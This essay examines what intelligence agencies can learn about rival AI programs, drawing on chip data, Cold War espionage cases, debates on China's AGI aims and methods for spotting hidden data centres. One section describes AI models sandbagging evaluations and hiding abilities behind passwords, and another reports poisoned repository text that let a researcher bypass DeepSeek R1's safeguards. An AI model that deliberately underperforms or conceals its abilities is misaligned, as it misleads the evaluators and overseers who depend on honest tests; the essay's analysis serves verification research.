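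Chip holdings are hard to count even with a lot of public data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This is strong evidence of a difference in resources, but it doesn't show where the chips are or how well each company uses them. Chinese developers have rented computing power in other Asian countries, so a count of chips inside China would be too low. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of having access to advanced Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. A rental contract could help confirm or refute such a claim, but it wouldn't show whether the company used the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions,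 which is what an analyst of capabilities most needs to know.

Government spending is also hard to observe. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) used the budgets of Chinese research institutes to estimate, with low confidence, that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Internal budgets would allow a better estimate, but only if officials used the same definition of AI throughout.

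Analysts using public data on methods may also infer a cause from a pattern. Mahmood argued that Chinese models stay a few months behind because their developers depend on distillation, since independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But Epoch's range of four to 14 months isn't very steady, and rivals who read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers might also trail by a few months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Only the laboratories' training records could settle the question. A human source could also describe approaches that failed, which can save a rival months of work.

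Insiders are less reliable on security, because a successful intruder tries not to be noticed. Mahmood reports that researchers at one American developer joke that their employer should call itself the leading Chinese laboratory, because all of its work is probably being spied on. A foreign service that heard the joke would learn that the researchers had little confidence in the developer's security, but not whether anyone had broken in.

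A developer may not know about some of its own safety problems. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted altered text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek later trained its R1 model on the text, and the researcher could then bypass the model's safeguards. A spy could not have learned of the flaw from DeepSeek's files or staff until somebody inside the company discovered it.

### A list of ways to look inside

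Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out the options more broadly in their May 2025 research agenda. They want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development, and either a halt or a race would depend on knowing what others are doing. Their list includes:

- spy networks and signals intelligence, in which they include hacking
- tracking of data centres, chips and chip production
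- ways to work out what a data centre is computing, perhaps from its use of electricity
- tracking of experts, such as those who vanish from public view or stop publishing
- analysis of public information
- other ways to verify what developers declare about their models
- an international whistleblower programme and an international interview programme
- access to the models themselves, possibly through espionage, and secure facilities for testing them

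Barnett and Scher offer these methods as topics for research and invite readers to add others. They don't rank the methods or report how well they work. Some need the rival's consent, or at least its tolerance. For example, a government has to negotiate to interview another country's engineers, but it can count chip factories from the air without permission.

The signs on the list are also ambiguous. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret state project, but she may equally have joined a company that no longer shares its results, or gone on leave. The sign becomes useful when several researchers in one speciality stop publishing at about the same time. Even then, analysts learn where to look but little about what the researchers have built.

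### Why testing a rival's model doesn't settle the question

Barnett and Scher give several reasons why testing a rival's model could mislead, even though access to the model seems like the most decisive item on the list.

The model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model could train it to fail at certain tasks, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform without such training. In either case, testers can have trouble distinguishing a deliberate wrong answer from a real mistake.

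A developer could also lock an ability behind a password, so that the model behaves like a weaker one until a user enters a secret phrase. Someone who had the weights could retrain the model, which might bring the hidden ability back. But if retraining revealed nothing, the tester still wouldn't know whether the model had a hidden ability.

Ordinary safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the British and American testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, because the public versions refuse many requests for help with hacking. A foreign analyst who tested only the public versions would therefore underestimate the American models. The Decoder suggests that these refusals might also explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on hacking. If Moonshot trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Claude, as Kratsios alleges, it would have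 had few hacking answers to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

The main problem is that nobody has a general method for finding the most a model can do. A successful test proves that the model has an ability, but a failed one shows only that it didn't succeed with those instructions, tools and amount of computing. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it had not tried to adapt its setup to them. When a model got stuck partway through a simulated attack, AISI also couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

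Tests can also miss a capability by chance. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who made only five attempts would see no successes about 59 percent of the time, and might report that the model couldn't do it. More attempts reduce this risk but take more time and money, and some important tasks take days. Barnett and Scher add that models may improve faster than researchers can write new tests, in which case a top score shows only that the test has become too easy.

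An analyst with a stolen model should therefore report what it has been shown to do and be much more cautious about claiming what it can't do. People who work with the model every day can help identify its limits. An engineer who has spent months trying hard to make it do a job, and watched it fail, has better evidence that it can't do that job than a foreign tester with a week and a fixed set of tasks.

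### How much inside sources have yielded

The best-known inside source on a rival's technology is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb as a member of the British mission at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Others at Los Alamos also passed on information, so Soviet scientists could compare accounts. They exploded their first bomb, closely modelled on the American design, in August 1949.

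Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which allows for a somewhat larger saving. Neither estimate can be tested. Spies could not supply uranium ore or build reactors, and getting the ore and building the reactors took up much of the four years. Soviet scientists also had to repeat many of the measurements, partly because their superiors feared that the material might be false.

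Most of this was copying, but Fuchs also supplied the kind of information a government would want about a rival's AI program. He reported how much uranium and plutonium the American plants were producing, so Soviet officials could estimate how many bombs the United States could make. They could not have learned that from photographs of the factories in 1945. An AI researcher who knew how many chips a laboratory had running, and what share it had set aside for its next model, could supply similar information. It would go out of date faster than a bomb design, which stayed useful for years, because a frontier model may have a successor within months.

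Fuchs was an exceptional source, so his case is a poor guide to what spies usually achieve. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (American Economic Review, 2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured the results of a whole service's spying. They used surviving records to match the information that informants sent to East Germany's foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989 to branches of industry. For each branch, they calculated how far East Germany trailed West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then examined whether the gap narrowed more in branches that had received more information.

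Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the espionage, the average productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the industries already closest to West German technology gained the most. The main doubt is whether espionage caused all of these gains, because the Stasi chose its targets. If it concentrated on industries that planners were already modernising, some of the gains came from the modernisation. The result did hold up when Glitz and Meyersson accounted for other ways technology could have reached the East.

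If the pattern carries over to AI, a laboratory only months behind the leader would gain more from stolen methods than one that lacked the staff and chips to use them. But the study can't measure the value of learning about a rival. A report that warned East German ministers how good a Western computer was might have changed their plans without raising any factory's output, and it would have counted in these figures as having no effect.

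## Can spies learn what rival researchers and officials intend?

Intentions are harder to learn than capabilities, partly because the rival may not have decided yet, as with the runway in Kent's briefing. An informant who reports in March that ministers have decided nothing may be right, even if they order a crash program in June.

Individual officials may have made up their minds when the government has not. Suppose the science ministry wants to put the country's scarce chips into one enormous training run, while the industry ministry wants to spread them among factories and hospitals. An agent in either ministry could, in good faith, report that ministry's plan as the government's. A decision is also easier to hide than a data centre, because only a handful of people need to know about it and satellites can't photograph it.

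A government's intentions also depend on what it believes about its rival. If Washington wrongly concludes that China is racing and speeds up its own program, Beijing may start to race in response, which would make the mistaken American estimate correct.

### How leaders and agencies judge intentions

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how governments dealt with this problem in three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. In an article version, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reports drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

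She compared several explanations of how observers infer a rival's long-term aims. According to the capabilities thesis, they look at its armed forces, because weapons are expensive and a state that is arming quickly probably means to use or threaten force. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at other actions that demand a sacrifice or carry risk, such as invading a weaker country, pulling out of one, or signing a binding arms treaty. These should reveal more than promises, which a peaceful and an aggressive government can make equally easily. The book's theoretical chapter, *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, also includes a rival's military doctrine, meaning how its forces plan to fight, among the possible signs of its aims.

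Yarhi-Milo's explanation is selective attention. She expected leaders to trust vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, and to interpret everything else to fit what they already believed. She expected intelligence agencies to rely on what they were best at measuring, usually weapons. If observers revise their view of a rival's intentions when it signs an arms treaty, that supports the behaviour thesis, while if they do so only once it scraps the weapons, that supports the capabilities thesis. Unlike selective attention, neither thesis predicts that leaders and agencies in the same government will consistently look at different evidence.

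In the late 1930s, Britain's military chiefs and its prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, judged Germany's intentions from different evidence. The Chiefs of Staff repeatedly inferred Germany's plans from its rate of rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler that September and came away believing that Hitler would keep his word. Over the following winter, intelligence reports that Hitler was considering an attack on the West led most of the Cabinet to doubt that his aims were limited, but Chamberlain preferred the optimistic reports of his ambassador in Berlin. He changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and broke a promise Hitler had made to him in person.

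American leaders also disagreed about what the same actions meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 transformed Carter's view of the Soviets, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought they were merely opportunistic. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed, but Gorbachev's concessions did not change the mind of his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The intelligence agencies' joint estimates tracked Soviet weapons and gave little weight to Gorbachev's other actions. The estimates could also be circular, because analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence of those intentions.

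Yarhi-Milo did not ask which judgements were right, and all three cases involve Western democracies assessing dictatorships. She acknowledges that the British case is a little unfair to the Chiefs of Staff, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job. But the pattern suggests where American judgements of China's AI program could go wrong. Agencies that have become good at counting chips may treat the chip count as evidence of what China's leaders want. A president who has met Xi Jinping may disregard the agencies and rely on his own impression of Xi. Yarhi-Milo said in an interview that intuition sometimes affects leaders more than intelligence reports do (Debenedetti 2016, *Q&A*).

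### The war scare of 1983

The war scare of 1983 is a better test of whether spies can judge a rival's intentions correctly, because both sides had good sources inside the other and historians can now read some of the records.

Soviet leaders feared a repeat of June 1941, when Germany's invasion caught them unprepared. According to the usual account, which the Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) follows, KGB head Yuri Andropov warned a secret meeting in May 1981 that the United States was preparing for war. The KGB and its allies set up Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was about to strike first. In September 1984, a later KGB chairman still described detecting any real threat of nuclear attack as the agency's most important task, in a letter released by the National Security Archive (2018), a research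 group.

In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its posts abroad a list of things to watch for. The signs that Soviet and East German officers considered over the next few years included unusually full government car parks, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closing of museums to move their collections to safety. Each could have an innocent cause. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that posts had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it, so the reports reaching headquarters could be more alarming than the officers' own views.

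Relations were bad that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and NATO, the Western military alliance, was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. In late October American bases tightened security after a bombing killed American marines in Beirut, and coded traffic between London and Washington increased as the two governments discussed the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. Both changes looked like signs of a coming attack.

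NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its annual exercise, Able Archer, from 7 to 11 November. Under Soviet doctrine, exercises were good cover for a real attack, and Moscow had used one this way before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Western intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram in which Moscow wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that preparations for a first strike might have begun.

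The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had an excellent source in Rainer Rupp, who had worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels since 1977 while spying for East Germany. He reported that he saw no sign of preparations for war. The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War* claims that this message persuaded the Soviets to call off an offensive. Rupp was more careful in the accompanying interview. He recalled telling East Berlin that no attack was planned "as far as I could see", and said he had never claimed to have prevented a world war.

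Gordievsky's reports that Soviet fear of an attack was growing gave London a very different picture of Moscow from Washington's. The British passed some of his reporting on to the Americans. In March 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda. A formal American estimate that May judged that they saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. According to a declassified review in the National Security Archive, American analysts had argued that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had expected an attack. The analysts were judging Soviet beliefs from the movements of Soviet forces, a habit Yarhi-Milo also found in her other cases.

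### How close did the danger come?

In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence reexamined the records, interviewed American and British officials, and rejected the American agencies' earlier conclusion. It decided that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive went further in *Able Archer 83* (2016), arguing that Soviet officials had feared the exercise might turn into a real attack.

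Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that this never happened at the top of the Soviet government. He used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, while most earlier accounts had relied on Western documents and on Gordievsky. He found that RYAN was still mainly a research project in 1983, intended to let computers combine intelligence from many sources. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said officials had not yet made the central decisions about RYAN. They didn't settle its list of 292 signs until 1986.

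The behaviour of Soviet leaders also fits Miles's account. The first meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, after the exercise dealt with domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner two months earlier. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved on to the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been a strange time to relax if Soviet commanders had suspected a trick. An East German military report written before the exercise also described the exercise's script in some detail and stated that the script did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation.

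Miles suggests that Gordievsky misread the KGB's habit of passing on unfounded rumours. No copy of the urgent telegram has turned up in the archives open to historians. Sergei Akhromeev, then a deputy head of the Soviet General Staff, accused Gordievsky of inventing the story to improve his standing in the West, and said that the General Staff would probably not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer. Akhromeev had his own reasons to deny that the Soviet command had panicked, but his point about access was fair, because Gordievsky could not see what the generals thought of the reports that KGB officers were told to collect.

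The sceptics can't rule out fear below the Politburo. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and in November 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and making policy from his sickbed. Unredacted points out that Rupp, whose account supports the case that Moscow was calm, said in the same interview that he had been told "the Russians are really scared". American intelligence released in 2021, after Miles's article appeared, suggests that the commander of a Soviet air army had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In those circumstances, an accident or a matching American alert could have been dangerous, whatever the Politburo believed.

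There is therefore little evidence that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a nuclear strike, but much stronger evidence that many Soviet officials feared the United States. The National Security Archive answers Reagan's question by saying the fear was partly real and partly propaganda. Even Andropov's view is unclear. In July 1981, two months after the meeting said to have launched RYAN, he told the head of East German intelligence that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

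Rupp and Gordievsky both seem to have reported honestly. Rupp was right that NATO's headquarters was not preparing for war, but he could not have known about a plan that Washington had kept from its allies. Gordievsky was right that the KGB was looking for signs of an attack, but that didn't prove the Soviet leadership expected one. Their reports were more reliable on what their own organisations were doing than on what the few people who controlled the weapons believed.

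### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or mainly want to spread today's AI through the economy. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI is a top priority.

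His strongest evidence comes from local government and state research bodies. Beijing's city authorities supported the founding of an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 they issued measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and a competition there drew more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a program that divided the field into branches such as brain-inspired intelligence and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots or other machines).

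Johnson's evidence about the national leadership depends more on interpretation. He infers an interest in AGI from a 2018 speech in which Xi called for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI, although he grants that Xi didn't use the term. He also treats the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as making AGI a national goal, but the passages he quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and the use of AI in industry and government. The Politburo did use the term in April 2023, when it told officials to attach importance to developing AGI. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. An official who endorses it may mean something much less ambitious than a machine that can do a scientist's job.

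Others think Beijing cares mostly about applications. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. The AI+ plan sets targets of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi also told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise applications, according to the official summary of the session. Johnson cites the same session for Xi's ambition to win an advantage in AI.

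Johnson replies that the choice between frontier research and wide use is a false one, because Chinese leaders expect each to support the other. That is plausible while there are enough chips and money for both. A better test of priorities would be who gets the chips in a shortage, but public plans rarely reveal this. Local governments and companies also have an incentive to label ordinary projects with whatever term the central government currently favours.

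Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either. Leading Chinese developers have far smaller computing budgets than their American rivals, which doesn't look like an all-out race. But export controls limit what those developers can buy, so their spending may reflect what they can get rather than what they want. In April, the security minister Chen Yixin called for technologies that China can't get from abroad. That fits both views, because a government would want such technologies whether it was racing to AGI or trying to secure reliable chips for its factories.

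Yarhi-Milo's categories suggest a third possibility. She distinguishes expansionist states, which are determined to change their position, from opportunistic states, which would like to but won't sacrifice much to do so, and from states that are content with things as they are. If we apply these categories loosely to AI, an opportunistic China would fund several laboratories, keep up with American research and put off deciding whether to race until AGI looked close or affordable. This would explain why some documents suggest that China is racing and others suggest that it isn't. Even someone present at the leaders' discussions would then find it hard to say whether China was racing.

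A well-placed source could still reveal a lot. Someone who had seen the relevant budgets could report whether the central government had funded a dedicated AGI project, how many chips it had set aside and whether it had set a deadline. A record of a leadership meeting might show what Xi meant by the term and whether anyone had argued against a race. But neither source could establish what the leaders would do after an American breakthrough or a serious accident, because they may not know themselves. If a source found no secret project, analysts would also have to ask whether one could exist outside the source's access, as with Rupp in Brussels.

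### What researchers and officials know

Researchers and officials could reveal different things about a rival's intentions. A researcher knows whether the latest training run met expectations, which problems the team has failed to solve, and whether colleagues believe the date their managers have announced for AGI. Low morale or several resignations might reveal that a program is in trouble long before its public results do. Researchers may also have doubts they don't share with their managers. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, relatives of Iraqi scientists told the CIA that the country's nuclear weapons work had stopped.

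Officials know about budgets, priorities and the conditions under which the government would step in. An official might know that ministers had agreed to seize control of a company's chips in a crisis, or that they would forbid the release of a model that could help build biological weapons. The company's researchers might never have heard of either decision. But the official might not know that the chips were too poorly connected to train a large model, or that the tests for dangerous abilities didn't work. Officials often learn about technical progress from executives who want more money, so an agent in a ministry may be repeating claims made to win funding.

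Secrecy can also keep people from knowing what others in their own group are doing. Georgii Kornienko, a senior Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1983, said the NATO exercise Able Archer never came to his attention, although air force commanders in East Germany and Poland had put aircraft on alert. An AI company might tell only a small team about a project for the armed forces and let everyone else believe they were working on a commercial assistant. A researcher outside the team could then sincerely deny that the project existed.

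A researcher in the laboratory and an official in the ministry would be much more useful as sources together than either would be alone, provided analysts kept their evidence separate. For example, the researcher might report that the model has stopped improving while the official reports that ministers have doubled its budget. The ministers might not have heard the bad news, or they might have heard it and decided that more money would solve the problem. An analyst could choose between these explanations by learning when the laboratory briefed the ministers and what it told them. The disagreement might also be the only sign that the rival had turned one of the sources into a double agent.

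## Could a state hide a major AI project from foreign intelligence?

A state would find it hard to hide the largest AI projects, which need huge buildings and as much electricity as a city. It could probably hide a project a hundredth of that size, and a lot of important AI research is smaller still. Below a certain size, foreign intelligence has to rely on people rather than satellites to find a project, and that can take a long time, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons program.

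### Detecting data centres of different sizes

Analysts often measure clusters of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. They think a state might be able to generate that power covertly, keeping it out of the grid's records. But nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is often visible in satellite images.

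*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this evidence weakens as facilities get smaller. The table covers facilities whose owners aren't trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Prospect of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Very good |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers beside a fairly small building | Good, mainly by satellite |
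| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

The 10,000-chip facility stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1,000-chip facility doesn't stand out in this way.

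Koopmanschap and Barten took the 10,000-chip limit from a single test, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the owners of the data centres in the test had no reason to disguise them. If a state were hiding its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be hard to conceal.

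Other methods of detection usually need the rival's cooperation. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records could reveal a building that draws the same power day and night, but the utility would have to hand them over, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough for analysts to check one by one, but a 0.1-megawatt load looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

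### Counting chips

An intelligence agency could also try to trace where AI chips went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites, none of which has to be very large. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

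Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's public accounts, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced about 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

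A million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000, but "unaccounted for" only means that the public record doesn't identify the owner. Most of these chips may belong to firms that nobody has looked into. It is very unlikely that one government has them all, so the limit on a hidden project is probably well below a million. The accounts also cover ownership much better than location. The facilities Epoch has identified house only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, although Epoch looked only for large, visible facilities. A company could be listed as owning 200,000 chips and still keep 20,000 of them at an undisclosed site.

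A count of imported chips also leaves out those a state makes itself. A government that controls its own chip factories can take some of their output before anyone records it, and foreign analysts would have to estimate production.

### Hiding a data centre underwater, underground or in plain sight

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find undeclared clusters, including infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections for hidden rooms inside declared data centres. It warns that an underwater site, or any other hidden site whose operators were careful about secrecy, would be hard to find with these methods.

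Companies have already run data centers underwater. Microsoft operated 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, sells computing from capsules off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) ask whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They estimate a power draw of about 150 megawatts, slightly more than Scher and Thiergart's figure, and conclude that power and cooling would be manageable.

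Maintaining a data center in a sealed capsule on the seabed would be much harder than on land. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such problems by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which they couldn't do inside the capsule. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the project would cost more and take longer.

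Once the cluster was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water as

ΔT = P ÷ (C × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released, C the heat capacity of a cubic metre of seawater, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and d the depth of water through which the heat mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. In a calm lake the water would warm by at least 0.7°C, so the obvious sheltered places are the worst ones.

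Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only from within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the rival's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise.

A project on the seabed would be easiest to detect while the state was building or repairing it. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need, and analysts can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government with something to hide would probably choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building instead, where technicians could walk in and equipment could arrive by truck. They didn't study those alternatives in the same detail, so their paper offers less reassurance about hidden projects on land.

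### Research needs far fewer chips

Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but developing better training methods may not. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the original papers on 36 innovations from the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to estimate how much computing power their inventors had used. About half needed hardware equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. One of these was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors trained their test models on a single machine with less than a tenth of the processing power of one H100.

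Barnett counted only published successes, so his figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more computing. He also had no data on the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The hardware needed for new ideas has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s. But satellites would probably miss a facility of that size too.

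Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. A secret laboratory could therefore find promising methods on a few dozen chips but would need far more chips to learn which methods were worth using. Foreign intelligence might detect the project during these larger tests. But if the state ran them in a known data centre, satellites would show nothing new, and analysts would need a source who knew what the chips were being used for.

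### People as evidence

A secret AI project needs skilled researchers, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An intelligence service could watch for several of them taking vaguely described new jobs in the same city, a company with no products hiring experts in chip networks, or payments for rented chips. Researchers usually record their experiments, so an intruder or informant might also find written evidence.

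In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because many companies have already stopped publishing their best methods.

Automation could remove much of this evidence. Researchers change jobs, attend conferences and complain to their spouses. If an AI system could run experiments, a state could copy it onto as many chips as it had, and the project would need fewer researchers. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, compute will be the only input left to detect. The chips that run the system would then matter more as evidence, though Scher thinks the project might need fairly few of them. In mid-2026, he wrote that people still played an important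 part in the work, but he expected this to change substantially within several years.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a much larger scientific project for about 15 years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention had no inspection system. Soon afterwards, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their program and placed much of it in a new organisation, Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. It did make some of these, which gave it an innocent reason to own fermenters and sealed laboratories.

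Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the organization employed more than 30,000 people at its height. The armed forces also had their own laboratories. Alibek had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that he believed could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they didn't know the scale of the violation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found that explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1992 he led the investigation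 that eventually established that the spores had been released into the air. Satellites had photographed several suspicious sites, but a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. American officials repeated the accusation throughout the 1980s but could not prove it or describe the whole program.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British during a business trip to France. He told them that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work and described efforts to make plague resistant to antibiotics. Britain and the United States could now ask Mikhail Gorbachev's government about particular institutes, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of them. The hosts denied everything and avoided many questions, but the visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as part of vaccine research.

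Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, the year Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program. Alibek had helped run the whole organisation and could describe its factories, stocks and wartime plans, whereas Pasechnik had known most about his own institute. Other specialists have doubted some of Alibek's claims, especially about combining smallpox with other viruses, but later research confirmed the broad outline of his account.

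Alibek had also taken part in a return visit to American laboratories in December 1991 and had seen no sign of a secret program. His superiors had long assumed that the United States had one too, a belief that American disinformation may have encouraged.

Biopreparat suggests that a state can employ thousands of people on a secret project for years before a senior insider defects. If Biopreparat averaged 20,000 staff over the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it had one such defection in 300,000 person-years of work. A secret AI project with 1,000 staff would accumulate 3,000 person-years in three years, so at the same rate, the chance of a comparable defection would be about 1 percent.

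This is only a crude estimate, and today's rate would probably be higher, because few Soviet scientists could travel abroad, while AI researchers often study or work in other countries and have friends there. But a government serious about secrecy could restrict its researchers' travel too. AI data centres also offer at least as good a cover story as vaccine plants, because the same chips can train a secret model at night and serve customers during the day.

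### Could an arms control agreement rely on intelligence?

In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and missile defences. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", which are remote methods such as satellites and radar that don't need the other side's permission. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. Scher notes that later treaties, up to New START, included similar provisions.

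Negotiators designed SALT I around what satellites could count, so it limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes rather than warheads. Later treaties that went further added inspections. Under SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, but the promise protected only monitoring consistent with international law and didn't give either side a right to recruit the other's scientists.

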